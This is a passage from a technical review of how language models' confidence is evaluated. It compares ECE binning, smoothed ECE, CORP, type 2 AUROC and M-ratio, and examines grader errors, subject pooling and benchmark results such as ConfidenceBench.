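The order of the models is stable at the extremes, as Ibrahim and Zaki say, and Opus 5 comes first under every method. But switching from equal-width to equal-mass bins moves Sonnet 5 from third to sixth of the 22, just behind Jev, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 11th to 15th. One of the study's hypotheses was that Jev would be better calibrated than every chat model. It fails under both methods, because three chat models beat Jev with equal-width bins and two do with equal-mass bins.

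Jev's ECE barely changed, probably because its scores are spread over the whole range and so have few ties. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECE didn't change either. That is expected for a model that is overconfident at almost every level, because the gaps between its confidence and its accuracy add up to the same total however they are grouped.

Ibrahim and Zaki infer that part of the Claude models' advantage with equal-width bins comes from their use of a few round numbers. But the equal-mass figures aren't necessarily more accurate. Each task had at most 500 items, so a bin held about 33. If a model were right 65% of the time and overconfident by seven points at every level, noise in bins of that size would raise its ECE from 0.07 to about 0.09. This could explain the increase for Opus 5 but not the much larger ones for Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. Those may come from errors that had cancelled out inside the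 equal-width bins, or from splitting answers with the same confidence between bins in an order related to correctness.

In Dai and Wang's test, equal-mass bins lowered ECE instead. Splitting bins can't lower ECE, so the equal-mass bins must have merged some answers that the equal-width bins kept apart, most likely those with rarely used low confidence values. Switching to equal-mass bins therefore doesn't change ECE in a predictable direction.

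### Remedies that keep the bins

For stated percentages, the simplest remedy is to give each distinct value its own bin, which leaves no boundaries to choose or ties to split. This also works for agreement among ten samples, which takes only a few values. The method assumes that there are many answers per value. The noise it adds to the reliability term is at most 0.25 times the number of values divided by the number of answers, or about 0.005 for 21 values and 1,000 answers. It is useless for token probabilities, because each bin would hold only one answer.

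Another remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Ferro and Fricker published such a correction for Murphy's terms in 2012. The accuracy aₖ of a bin with nₖ answers has a variance that one can estimate as aₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1). Averaging this over the bins gives the correction

V = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × aₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1).

The corrected terms are

reliability − V

resolution − V + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

uncertainty + b(1 − b)/(N − 1),

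and they still add up to the same total. For the calibrated model with 15 bins of 20, V averages 0.0105, which brings the expected reliability down to 0. For the sorting model, with its 1,000 answers in two large groups, V is only 0.0003.

The method needs at least two answers in every bin. It makes the terms correct only on average, so a calibrated model will get a negative reliability term in about half of all tests, which is hard to interpret. It corrects for noise, but errors can still cancel inside wide bins. ECE has no equally simple correction because it uses absolute values. An evaluator can instead simulate the noise by keeping the confidence values, repeatedly drawing new correctness labels at random as if the model were calibrated, and recalculating ECE each time. The average is the ECE to expect from a calibrated model on the same test.

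The monotone sweep, which Roelofs and colleagues proposed in 2022, chooses the number of bins from the data. It assumes that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, so any fall from one bin to the next must be noise. The evaluator starts with one bin and adds one at a time, usually keeping the bins equal in mass, until some bin is less accurate than the one below it. ECE is then calculated with the previous number of bins. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used this method to measure the calibration of 30 open models. They report that Roelofs and colleagues found less bias from binning and better detection of miscalibration.

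The sweep uses few bins when confidence carries little information. With the calibrated model near 70%, the first two bins are in the wrong order about half the time, which leaves a single bin and an average ECE of 0.02 instead of 0.08. But a model with weak discrimination may really be underconfident at some levels and overconfident at others, and a single bin would hide this. The sweep also doesn't specify how to split ties.

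### Smoothing instead of binning

Smoothed ECE has no boundaries at all. In the version that Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, each answer contributes its error, y − c, to the region around its confidence value instead of to one bin. A bell curve of width σ, folded back at 0 and 1, determines how the error spreads. If K(t, cᵢ) is the height at point t of the curve centred on cᵢ, the smoothed ECE is

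∫ |(1/N) Σᵢ K(t, cᵢ)(yᵢ − cᵢ)| dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Errors in opposite directions cancel if their confidence values are close together compared with σ. To avoid an arbitrary choice of width, the method uses the σ at which the result equals σ itself. A badly calibrated model thus gets more smoothing than a nearly calibrated one.

For the invented model whose confidence is always 90%, 95% or 100%, this gives about 0.023. Lowering the 90% confidences to 89.9% would hardly change that result, but it could move binned ECE from 0 to 0.024. The sorting model's errors all have the same sign, so its result is 0.154, the same as its ordinary ECE.

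The method assumes that nearby confidence values mean nearly the same thing. This is reasonable for probabilities from a probe but less so for a model that uses 99% and 100% for very different situations. The result still contains sampling noise and is harder to explain to a user than a statement such as "answers with 90% confidence are right 53% of the time".

### CORP and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

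Dimitriadis and colleagues developed CORP to choose the bins automatically and to provide a graph and a decomposition of the score at the same time. Like the sweep, it assumes that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. It finds the best-fitting curve with that property by isotonic regression, using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Sort the answers from lowest to highest confidence, putting answers with equal confidence in one block. Give each block its observed accuracy.
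2. Go through the blocks in order. If a block is less accurate than the one before it, pool the two and give the new block their combined accuracy.
3. Compare the new block with the one before it, and keep pooling backwards until the order is right.
4. Continue to the end. The remaining blocks are the bins.

Here is a run with eight answers:

| Confidence | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
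|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The answer given at 60% confidence is right and the one at 70% is wrong, so the algorithm pools them into a block with 50% accuracy. The answers at 75% and 80% confidence are right, but the one at 85% is wrong. Pooling the last two gives 50% accuracy, which is below the 100% accuracy at 75% confidence, so the algorithm pools all three, for 67% accuracy. That is higher than the first block's 50%, so the pooling stops.

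CORP then compares the same three scores as Siegert's method. The Brier score is 0.2238 for the original confidence values, 0.1458 for the recalibrated ones and 0.2344 for always stating the base rate of 62.5%. The miscalibration term is 0.2238 − 0.1458 = 0.078, and the discrimination term is 0.2344 − 0.1458 = 0.089. Neither term is ever negative, the three parts always add up exactly, and the method works with any proper score. Once the answers are sorted, the algorithm's running time grows in proportion to their number, so computing time is rarely an obstacle.

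If there are only a few distinct confidence values and accuracy rises with each, as for the sorting model, CORP's terms are identical to Murphy's. They differ when accuracy falls as confidence rises. Murphy's formula gives perfect resolution to Yates's market analyst, whose forecasts were always the wrong way round, whereas CORP pools all the forecasts into one block and gives a discrimination term of 0. This suits an overseer who will treat higher confidence as a sign of higher accuracy, but CORP can't detect the information in a reversed signal.

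In simulations with calibrated forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP estimated the true accuracy curve with less error than every binning method they tried, at every sample size, including small ones. But halving that error takes about four times as many answers if confidence has a few fixed values, and about eight times as many if it varies continuously.

The miscalibration term is also too high on small samples, because the recalibrated values come from the same answers that CORP scores. Even a calibrated model then appears to benefit from recalibration. If the chance of being right is p for every answer and all the confidence values differ slightly, the expected miscalibration term is

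[p(1 − p)/N] × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

For the calibrated model near 70%, CORP's expected miscalibration term is 0.0044 with 300 answers and 0.0006 with 3,000, compared with 0.0105 and 0.00105 for 15 equal-mass bins. The discrimination term is too high by nearly as much. CORP therefore removes the arbitrary choice of bins and cuts the bias by more than half in the 300-answer example, but doesn't eliminate it. With eight answers and a 76% chance of success on each, the formula gives 0.06 for a calibrated model, so the 0.078 in the worked run is very weak evidence of miscalibration.

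For rain forecasts in Niamey, for example, a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the base rate. The score was worse because the model's miscalibration term under CORP, 0.066, was larger than its discrimination term, 0.044. The other three forecasts had miscalibration terms of 0.017 to 0.022. With 86 days of data, the formula gives a miscalibration term of about 0.014 even for calibrated forecasts that barely vary, so much of those three values could be noise.

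CORP can draw a band around the line of perfect calibration to help distinguish real miscalibration from chance variation. It simulates outcomes as if the forecasts were calibrated, reruns the algorithm on each simulated set and marks the range that contains 90% of the resulting curves at each confidence level. A curve that leaves the band is evidence of real miscalibration. The method assumes that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable. A test set with many near-copies of the same question violates this assumption, which makes the band too narrow.

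Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recommend fitting the recalibration curve on different answers from those used to test it, either by keeping a separate set or by rotating through parts of the data. The reliability term is then the average distance between the stated confidence and the recalibrated values on the test answers. Separating the answers prevents the curve from fitting noise in the test set, but requires more labelled data or repeated fitting. Some upward bias remains, because random errors in the fitted curve also add to the distance. One could instead measure how much recalibration improves the score on the test answers. For a calibrated model, the result then tends to fall below zero, because noise in the curve makes good confidence values slightly worse.

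## Which choices distort measures of discrimination?

Type 2 AUROC uses only the order of the confidence values, so it avoids the binning problems of ECE. But an evaluator still has to choose a measure and decide which answers count as right and which questions to analyse together. Each choice can change which of two models seems to monitor itself better.

### AUROC or M-ratio

Servajean and Servajean compared the two measures on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model did three tasks with two possible answers and rated its confidence in every answer from 1 to 5. In the sentiment task, it judged whether a text was positive or negative, and in the source task, whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The third was the missing-word task described earlier. Each model judged 20,000 texts for sentiment and 10,000 in each of the other tasks. The sentiment task needed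 more because errors were rare. A model with a d′ of 3.24 that favours neither answer is right about 95% of the time, so 20,000 texts produce only about 1,050 errors.

| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Source | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
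| Source | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Source | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The two measures mostly agree about models that do the same task equally well. In the sentiment task, where the three d′ values are almost identical, DeepSeek ranks last on both measures.

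AUROC and the M-ratio disagree when one model does different tasks. GPT-5's M-ratio stays between 0.83 and 0.87, with no significant differences between tasks, while its AUROC ranges from 0.73 to 0.87. Judged by AUROC alone, GPT-5 would seem to monitor itself much better when it judges sentiment. DeepSeek's AUROC is lowest in the missing-word task, where its M-ratio is highest, although its three M-ratios don't differ significantly either. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC has a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′ but only 0.67 with the M-ratio.

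Servajean and Servajean highlight a pair of results that M-ratio and AUROC rank in opposite orders, with both differences statistically significant. Mistral in the source task has a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek in the sentiment task (0.77 against 0.69) but a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.80). The M-ratio gap is wider between GPT-5 in the source task and DeepSeek in the sentiment task (0.87 against 0.69), and GPT-5 also has the lower AUROC (0.73 against 0.80).

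Both measures give accurate information. DeepSeek's ratings pick out its errors better in the sentiment task, but DeepSeek has much more information to work with there, and its ratings use a smaller share of it.

### Questions without a two-way answer

Rahnev notes that most measures of metacognition apply only to tasks with two choices, and most tests of language models don't use such tasks. A researcher can still calculate an M-ratio for open-ended questions by relabelling the data. The researcher treats right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus. Confidence above some middle cutoff counts as the response "right", confidence below it counts as "wrong", and the distance from the cutoff is the confidence rating.

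This defeats the purpose of the ratio because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness. The middle cutoff gives d′, and the finer levels on either side of it give meta-d′. If confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, both measures equal the distance between the two peaks, and their ratio is 1.

If the peaks are half a standard deviation apart for one model and two standard deviations apart for another, the models' AUROCs are 0.64 and 0.92, so the second model's confidence is far more informative. But both models have an M-ratio of 1. The ratio can differ from 1 only because of sampling noise or because the curves aren't bell curves of equal width, and neither is related to efficiency. This is why Cacioli abandoned the M-ratio for open questions.

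The objection is also relevant to a claim about how to ask models for their confidence. *Rescaling Confidence* (Dai, 2026) describes the same experiment as Dai and Wang's study of round numbers. Six models rated their confidence on scales of different lengths, and every model had its highest M-ratio on the scale from 0 to 20. The ratios were 0.03 to 0.07 higher than on the usual scale from 0 to 100, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.92 to 0.95. The scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest ratios.

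Two of the three question sets were multiple-choice and the third consisted of mathematics problems with numerical answers, so none was two-way. Dai describes d′ as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, which is already the type 2 task. Dai calculates meta-d′ from the shares of right and wrong answers above a confidence cutoff, set at 90% of the scale in one analysis and 95% in another. If d′ comes from the same table of confidence and correctness, the ratio should again be 1 when the bell curves are equally wide.

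The published ratios on the 0–100 scale run from 0.62 to 0.92, which fits neither that prediction nor a genuine type 1 d′. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its M-ratio gives the d′ used, which is between 1.9 and 2.0 for all six models, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the implied d′ is 1.81 on the 0–5 scale and 2.01 on the 0–100 scale, while its accuracy stays at 76%. Type 1 d′ measures skill at the task, so it shouldn't change when only the confidence scale does.

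On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 66% of its answers a confidence of 100. Of those answers, 83% were right, compared with 82% of all its answers. Even if its lower ratings perfectly separated the remaining right answers from the wrong ones, its AUROC couldn't exceed about 0.59. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 0.63 and 0.64 on the other two question sets. But Dai reports an average AUROC of 0.79, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

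The 0–20 scale may still be better. Each model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so comparisons within one model don't need to correct for d′, and meta-d′ was also highest at 0–20. However, a fixed cutoff at 90% of the scale treats similar ratings differently. Only a 10 exceeds it on the 0–10 scale, so a 9 counts as low confidence, while a 95 on the 0–100 scale counts as high. Comparing AUROCs over all the ratings on each scale would avoid this problem. Until someone does that with consistent data, the advantage of the 0–20 scale is a plausible hypothesis.

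Servajean and Servajean are more tolerant of relabelling. They write that researchers can use it to apply the meta-d′ framework to open questions, but warn that some of the framework's assumptions may then fail. Where the framework doesn't apply, they advise caution in comparing conditions that differ in performance or bias. Relabelling is reasonable for meta-d′ on its own, since the distance between the two confidence curves is a legitimate measure of discrimination. But the M-ratio also requires a separate measure of the task, which relabelling doesn't provide. A researcher who needs an M-ratio for factual knowledge would do better to ask true-or-false questions.

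### How the answers are graded

All these measures rely on the correctness labels being right. Cacioli's study shows the risk, because its successive versions reached different conclusions from the same 224,000 answers by four small open models.

The original version used the M-ratio. The next version replaced it with meta-I divided by the entropy of correctness (normalised meta-I), which reversed the finding about which models were more efficient. On trivia questions, more accurate models now seemed to have less self-knowledge, with a rank correlation of −1 between accuracy and normalised meta-I. Confidence removed 33% of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right for Mistral, the least accurate model (42.7%), but only 14% for Gemma 2, the most accurate (60.0%).

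Cacioli treated this result cautiously. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect inverse order would arise by chance one time in 24. The result could also have a simple explanation that doesn't involve self-monitoring, which is that a more accurate model avoids the obvious mistakes, and the near misses that remain are harder to detect.

Much of the effect came from the scorer, so the explanation was largely unnecessary. The scorer accepted a response only if it matched a listed answer exactly or was at least 85% similar to one as a string of characters. It would reject "The capital of Australia is Canberra", which is only about 36% similar to "Canberra". It missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. The next version also accepted responses that contained a listed answer. The rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on the trivia questions and 0 on a second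 set, Natural Questions. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower arises by chance one time in six. Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse link.

Random grading errors would have had the opposite effect on Mistral. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) analyses errors that are unrelated to confidence once one knows whether the answer is truly right. Such errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Let p be the share of answers marked right that are truly right, and q the share of answers marked wrong that are truly wrong. Then

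measured AUROC − 0.5 = (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

The factor p + q − 1 is the same for every confidence signal attached to the same answers, so with enough data, a grader that does better than chance still ranks stated confidence, token probabilities and probes correctly. But the factor can differ between models. Two equally good models could get different AUROCs simply because one writes longer answers and the grader misjudges more of them. The sorting model's AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.67 if a grader marked a random 26% of its right answers wrong, and to 0.61 if the grader marked 53% of them wrong.

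Errors related to confidence can push the result in either direction. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 100 of the sorting model's 800 right answers:

| Right answers that the grader rejects | Measured type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.73 |
| 100 from those with 99% confidence | 0.66 |
| 100 from those with 90% confidence | 0.90 |

In the last row, the model seems better at spotting its own errors because its low confidence partly predicts the grader's mistakes. Something similar probably happened to Mistral. Correcting random errors would have raised its normalised meta-I, but in arts and literature, for example, it fell from 0.337 to 0.213, so Mistral must have tended to give low confidence to the right answers that the scorer had rejected. The figure for the base version of Llama 3 hardly changed in the same domain (0.330 to 0.324).

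Length can produce this link because it can affect both the grader and the confidence signal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a test that used the number of tokens in a response as a confidence signal. The signal performed competitively when the grader measured resemblance to a reference answer with the standard metrics ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but it came last with a grader unaffected by length. The paper's own experiments avoid the problem by comparing numerical answers or the letters of multiple-choice options. However, a response that the program can't match to any option still counts as wrong, so the bias returns if long responses fail to match more often.

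*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that a language model's verdicts as a grader can change with the prompt, the model family or from one run to the next. The paper also tests how far picking the most favourable grader could improve a chosen method's ranking, and finds that the choice of grader can change which methods rank highest.

In Cacioli's data, the grader mattered more than the choice between AUROC and meta-I. The two measures ranked the four models identically before and after the grader was corrected, but the correction moved Mistral from first place to third. Gemma 2's confidence was still the least informative on both question sets, and the most informative model still scored about twice as high as Gemma 2 on the trivia questions. But the corrected grader is also inaccurate. When people checked another 630 responses from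 seven models, 18.4% of those it had rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Small differences in the corrected ranking could therefore also come from the grader.

### Mixing easy and hard subjects

A test with perfect grading can still give a misleading AUROC if it combines questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model answers 500 questions in an easy subject, all with 90% confidence, and 500 in a hard subject, all with 60% confidence.

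| Subject | Confidence | Right | Wrong | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 450 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 60% | 250 | 250 | 0.50 |
| Both together | | 700 | 300 | 0.74 |

Within each subject, confidence says nothing about which answers are right. But the combined AUROC also compares answers from different subjects. There are 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 112,500 of them, the right answer is from the easy subject and the wrong one from the hard subject, so the right answer has higher confidence. The reverse is true in 12,500 pairs. The other 85,000 pairs come from a single subject and are tied. The area is therefore

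(112,500 + 0.5 × 85,000) / 210,000 = 0.74.

The AUROC depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. With 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.65. Pooling subjects can also lower the AUROC if a model is more confident in subjects where it is less accurate.

Whether 0.74 is misleading depends on what it is for. An overseer benefits from checking all 500 answers in the hard subject, because that will catch 250 of the 300 errors, but a list of the model's accuracy by subject would identify those answers just as well. The 0.74 doesn't show that the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones within a subject, and an overseer who uses the model only for the hard subject will get no help from its confidence.

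Varying a task's difficulty can inflate measures of discrimination, even the M-ratio, which divides meta-d′ by d′. In *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, Rahnev and Fleming (2019) compared a single level of difficulty with staircase procedures, which keep adjusting a task's difficulty while a person does it. The staircases raised the type 2 AUROC, phi, meta-d′, the M-ratio and the difference between meta-d′ and d′. The texts that Servajean and Servajean used presumably varied in difficulty too. If so, their M-ratios of 0.65 to 0.90 may be too high, which would strengthen their conclusion that the models don't use all the information they have.

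Meteorologists face the same problem when they combine forecasts for different places and seasons. Hamill and Juras (2006) explain in *Measuring forecast skill* that many scores that assume an event is about equally common in every sample give forecasters undeserved credit when its frequency varies. Suppose it rains on half of all days in one town and a tenth of days in another, and a forecaster always states the local frequency. The average Brier score over both towns is 0.17, better than the 0.21 from always stating the combined frequency of 30%. The forecaster appears to have skill, even though the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones in either town.

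An evaluator can detect the effect by calculating the AUROC separately for each subject, or by comparing right and wrong answers only within the same subject. Separate results also show real differences between subjects. With Cacioli's corrected labels, Gemma 2's confidence removed 27.5% of the uncertainty about its answers on pop culture and entertainment but only 7.9% on science and technology, which was the weakest subject for all four models.

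### Ties, coarse ratings and small samples

AUROC depends on the rule for scoring pairs with equal confidence. The standard rule counts each tie as half a correct ranking, which gives the sorting model an AUROC of 0.84. Counting ties as failures would give 0.69, and counting them as successes would give 0.98. For the constant model, the three rules give 0.5, 0 and 1.

Even with the standard rule, coarse ratings lower the AUROC. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 has an AUROC of 0.80 if its ratings can take any value. With only two ratings, its AUROC is at most 0.73, and it drops to 0.61 if the observer gives the higher rating to 90% of its answers. Its meta-d′ is 2 in all three cases, because meta-d′ accounts for the position of the cutoffs.

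Limited use of the rating scale probably explains part of the disagreement between AUROC and M-ratio in Servajean and Servajean's experiment. The models used the full five-point scale only in the sentiment task, and elsewhere Mistral used essentially two ratings. In the source task, Mistral's meta-d′ was 1.77. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.77 and finely graded ratings would have an AUROC of about 0.77, but Mistral's was 0.67. The lower AUROC is still relevant to an overseer, who has only the ratings the model gives. But it might improve if the model used more of the scale, without any change in what the model can detect.

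Small samples affect AUROC and meta-I differently. If confidence is uninformative and finely graded, AUROC is as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it, so it is unbiased but can be very noisy. The noise depends mainly on the number of errors. In a test of 1,000 answers, AUROC's standard deviation is about 0.02 if 200 are wrong and about 0.065 if only 20 are wrong. A highly accurate model can therefore have an AUROC of 0.6 by luck, even on a fairly large test.

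Meta-I, by contrast, tends to be too high in small samples, as noted earlier. For uninformative confidence with K levels and N answers, the expected error is roughly

(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 20 confidence levels and 300 answers, the estimate of how much information confidence carries is too high by 0.046 bits. If the model is right 80% of the time, confidence that carries no information will seem to remove about 6% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. With 3,000 answers, the error is a tenth as large.

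Cacioli's correction, described earlier, estimates this error by shuffling the confidence values among the answers. The shuffled values also show how often chance alone would produce a result as high as the real one. With eight confidence levels, the correction for each model is about 0.001 bits across all 5,000 trivia questions and about 0.008 bits for the 634 questions on science and technology. The correction can subtract slightly too much when confidence is very informative. If every answer at some level is right, that level adds less random error to the original estimate than to the shuffled ones.

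## What do separate measurements show about current models?

When researchers measure calibration and discrimination separately, the signal that does best on one often doesn't do best on the other. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals (stated confidence, a probe, and agreement among ten samples) on 842 test questions about facts and mathematics. The models, small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, got 28% of the questions right.

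| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but its resolution is only half that of agreement among samples. Agreement has the best Brier score because its resolution is 0.032 higher than that of stated confidence, while its reliability error is only 0.006 higher. Always stating the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.202.

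The low ECE of stated confidence comes largely from recalibration. The models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". Ghosh and colleagues turned the labels into fixed probabilities, then recalibrated these separately for each combination of model and question set. Suppose a model is right 27% of the time when it says "certain" and 22% of the time otherwise. Recalibration turns "certain" into 27% and the other labels into 22%, which are almost perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for choosing which answers to check. In nine of the ten combinations, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 50%. Without recalibration, ECE would be much higher. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models usually gave 90 or more, as described earlier, which is far too high for questions like these.

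Recalibrating each combination separately also adds some resolution, because the recalibrated values are higher for easy question sets than for hard ones. This is mostly why the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after recalibration. If all three signals gained about the same amount of resolution, agreement among samples has more than twice the resolution of stated confidence within a single set.

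The differences in ECE are less certain than the differences in resolution. With 842 questions and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated signal could have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. Ghosh and colleagues predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst, but this prediction failed on a larger pool of questions, where the three ECEs ranged only from 0.036 to 0.043.

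### Equal discrimination, different calibration

Two signals can also rank answers equally well but differ in calibration. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses 554 placement decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a task with images. The model was right 53% of the time. Its token probabilities averaged 97% and its stated confidence 55%, so their ECEs were far apart (0.442 and 0.152), but their AUROCs were almost the same (0.644 and 0.648). Rescaling the token probabilities reduced their ECE to 0.157. Neither signal was very useful. Always stating the base rate would give a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than the 0.253 for stated confidence.

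*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. A probe and the model's stated confidence had nearly the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When stated confidence was about 93%, the model was right 70% of the time. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on forecasts already marked right or wrong. Recalibrating stated confidence with the same labels might have removed most of the difference in ECE.

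The probes improved both properties in two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI:

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Some of the probes' advantage in AUROC may come from reasoning text that had already revealed the answer or its probability. When Sarfati and colleagues removed such cases, the advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where it was no longer statistically significant.

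When confidence is measured can matter as much as which signal is used. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence models state before and after solving a problem. In mathematics, the AUROC of the confidence stated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.500 (chance) before solving to 0.791 after. The gains were modest for factual recall. Reasoning seems to add little in forecasting, where probes of Eternis-Forecaster 8B already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model began to reason. One possible explanation is that working through a mathematical problem exposes difficulties that weren't apparent at the start, while thinking longer about a news event provides no new evidence.

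### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

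The benchmark reports accuracy, ECE and Brier scores but no separate measure of discrimination. Each Brier score gives some information about discrimination when compared with the uncertainty term, which is the score a model would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. The last column of the table shows the percentage improvement over that score.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Uncertainty | Improvement |
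|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0% |
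| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini's is low largely because it made fewer mistakes. Opus 4.6 made more, but its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Resolution equals uncertainty minus the Brier score, plus reliability. Reliability is at least the square of the ECE, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Opus 4.6's resolution is therefore at least 0.079 + 0.005 = 0.084, and Gemini's is at least 0.040 + 0.007 = 0.047. These are only lower bounds, but Gemini's resolution could match Opus 4.6's only if Gemini's calibration errors were very large on a few answers and small on the rest.

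ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the model with the lowest Brier score the best calibrated, which mixes the two properties. By ECE, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, and the volunteer was ahead of both. The paper also compares every model with a score of 0.1875, which a respondent would get by guessing at random and stating 25%. Five models did worse than that. Two of the five, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still did better than they would have by always stating their own accuracy, so their confidence was of some use.

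The mix of easy and hard categories accounts for part of the resolution. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial questions right, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the book questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. (These figures average 66%, not the 70.5% overall accuracy that the paper reports.) Someone who used only these category averages as their confidence in each answer would have a resolution of 0.068, more than half of what the volunteer's Brier score implies, even if they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones within any category. The models probably benefited from the mix in the same way.

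OpenAI's GPT-5 had similar accuracy (75% to 77%) and ECE (0.067 to 0.078) on the test at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 with low effort to about 0.12 with standard or high effort. More reasoning may therefore have improved discrimination rather than calibration, although the scores also varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

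*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models on 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. In five of the areas, the model answered each question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is the share of wrong answers the model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew.

Choices to keep or withdraw an answer can measure only discrimination, because they aren't probabilities and can't be calibrated. If keeping an answer counts as high confidence, the measure is the type 2 hit rate (the share of correct answers kept) minus the type 2 false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers kept), and the type 2 AUROC is (1 + this difference)/2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average difference, 39.4 percentage points, or an AUROC of 0.70. GPT-5.4's was 27.9 points, or 0.64. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was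 −1.0 points, about chance.

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, so its result may reflect a low confidence threshold for keeping answers rather than a lack of information about which were right. Suppose a model's confidence in right and wrong answers forms two bell curves that are 1.2 standard deviations apart. If it withdraws every answer below the midpoint, the share of right answers it keeps is 45 percentage points higher than the share of wrong answers it keeps. If the threshold is low enough that it keeps 99% of its right answers, the difference falls to 12 points. Gemini's stated probabilities on ConfidenceBench were clearly informative, which supports this explanation.

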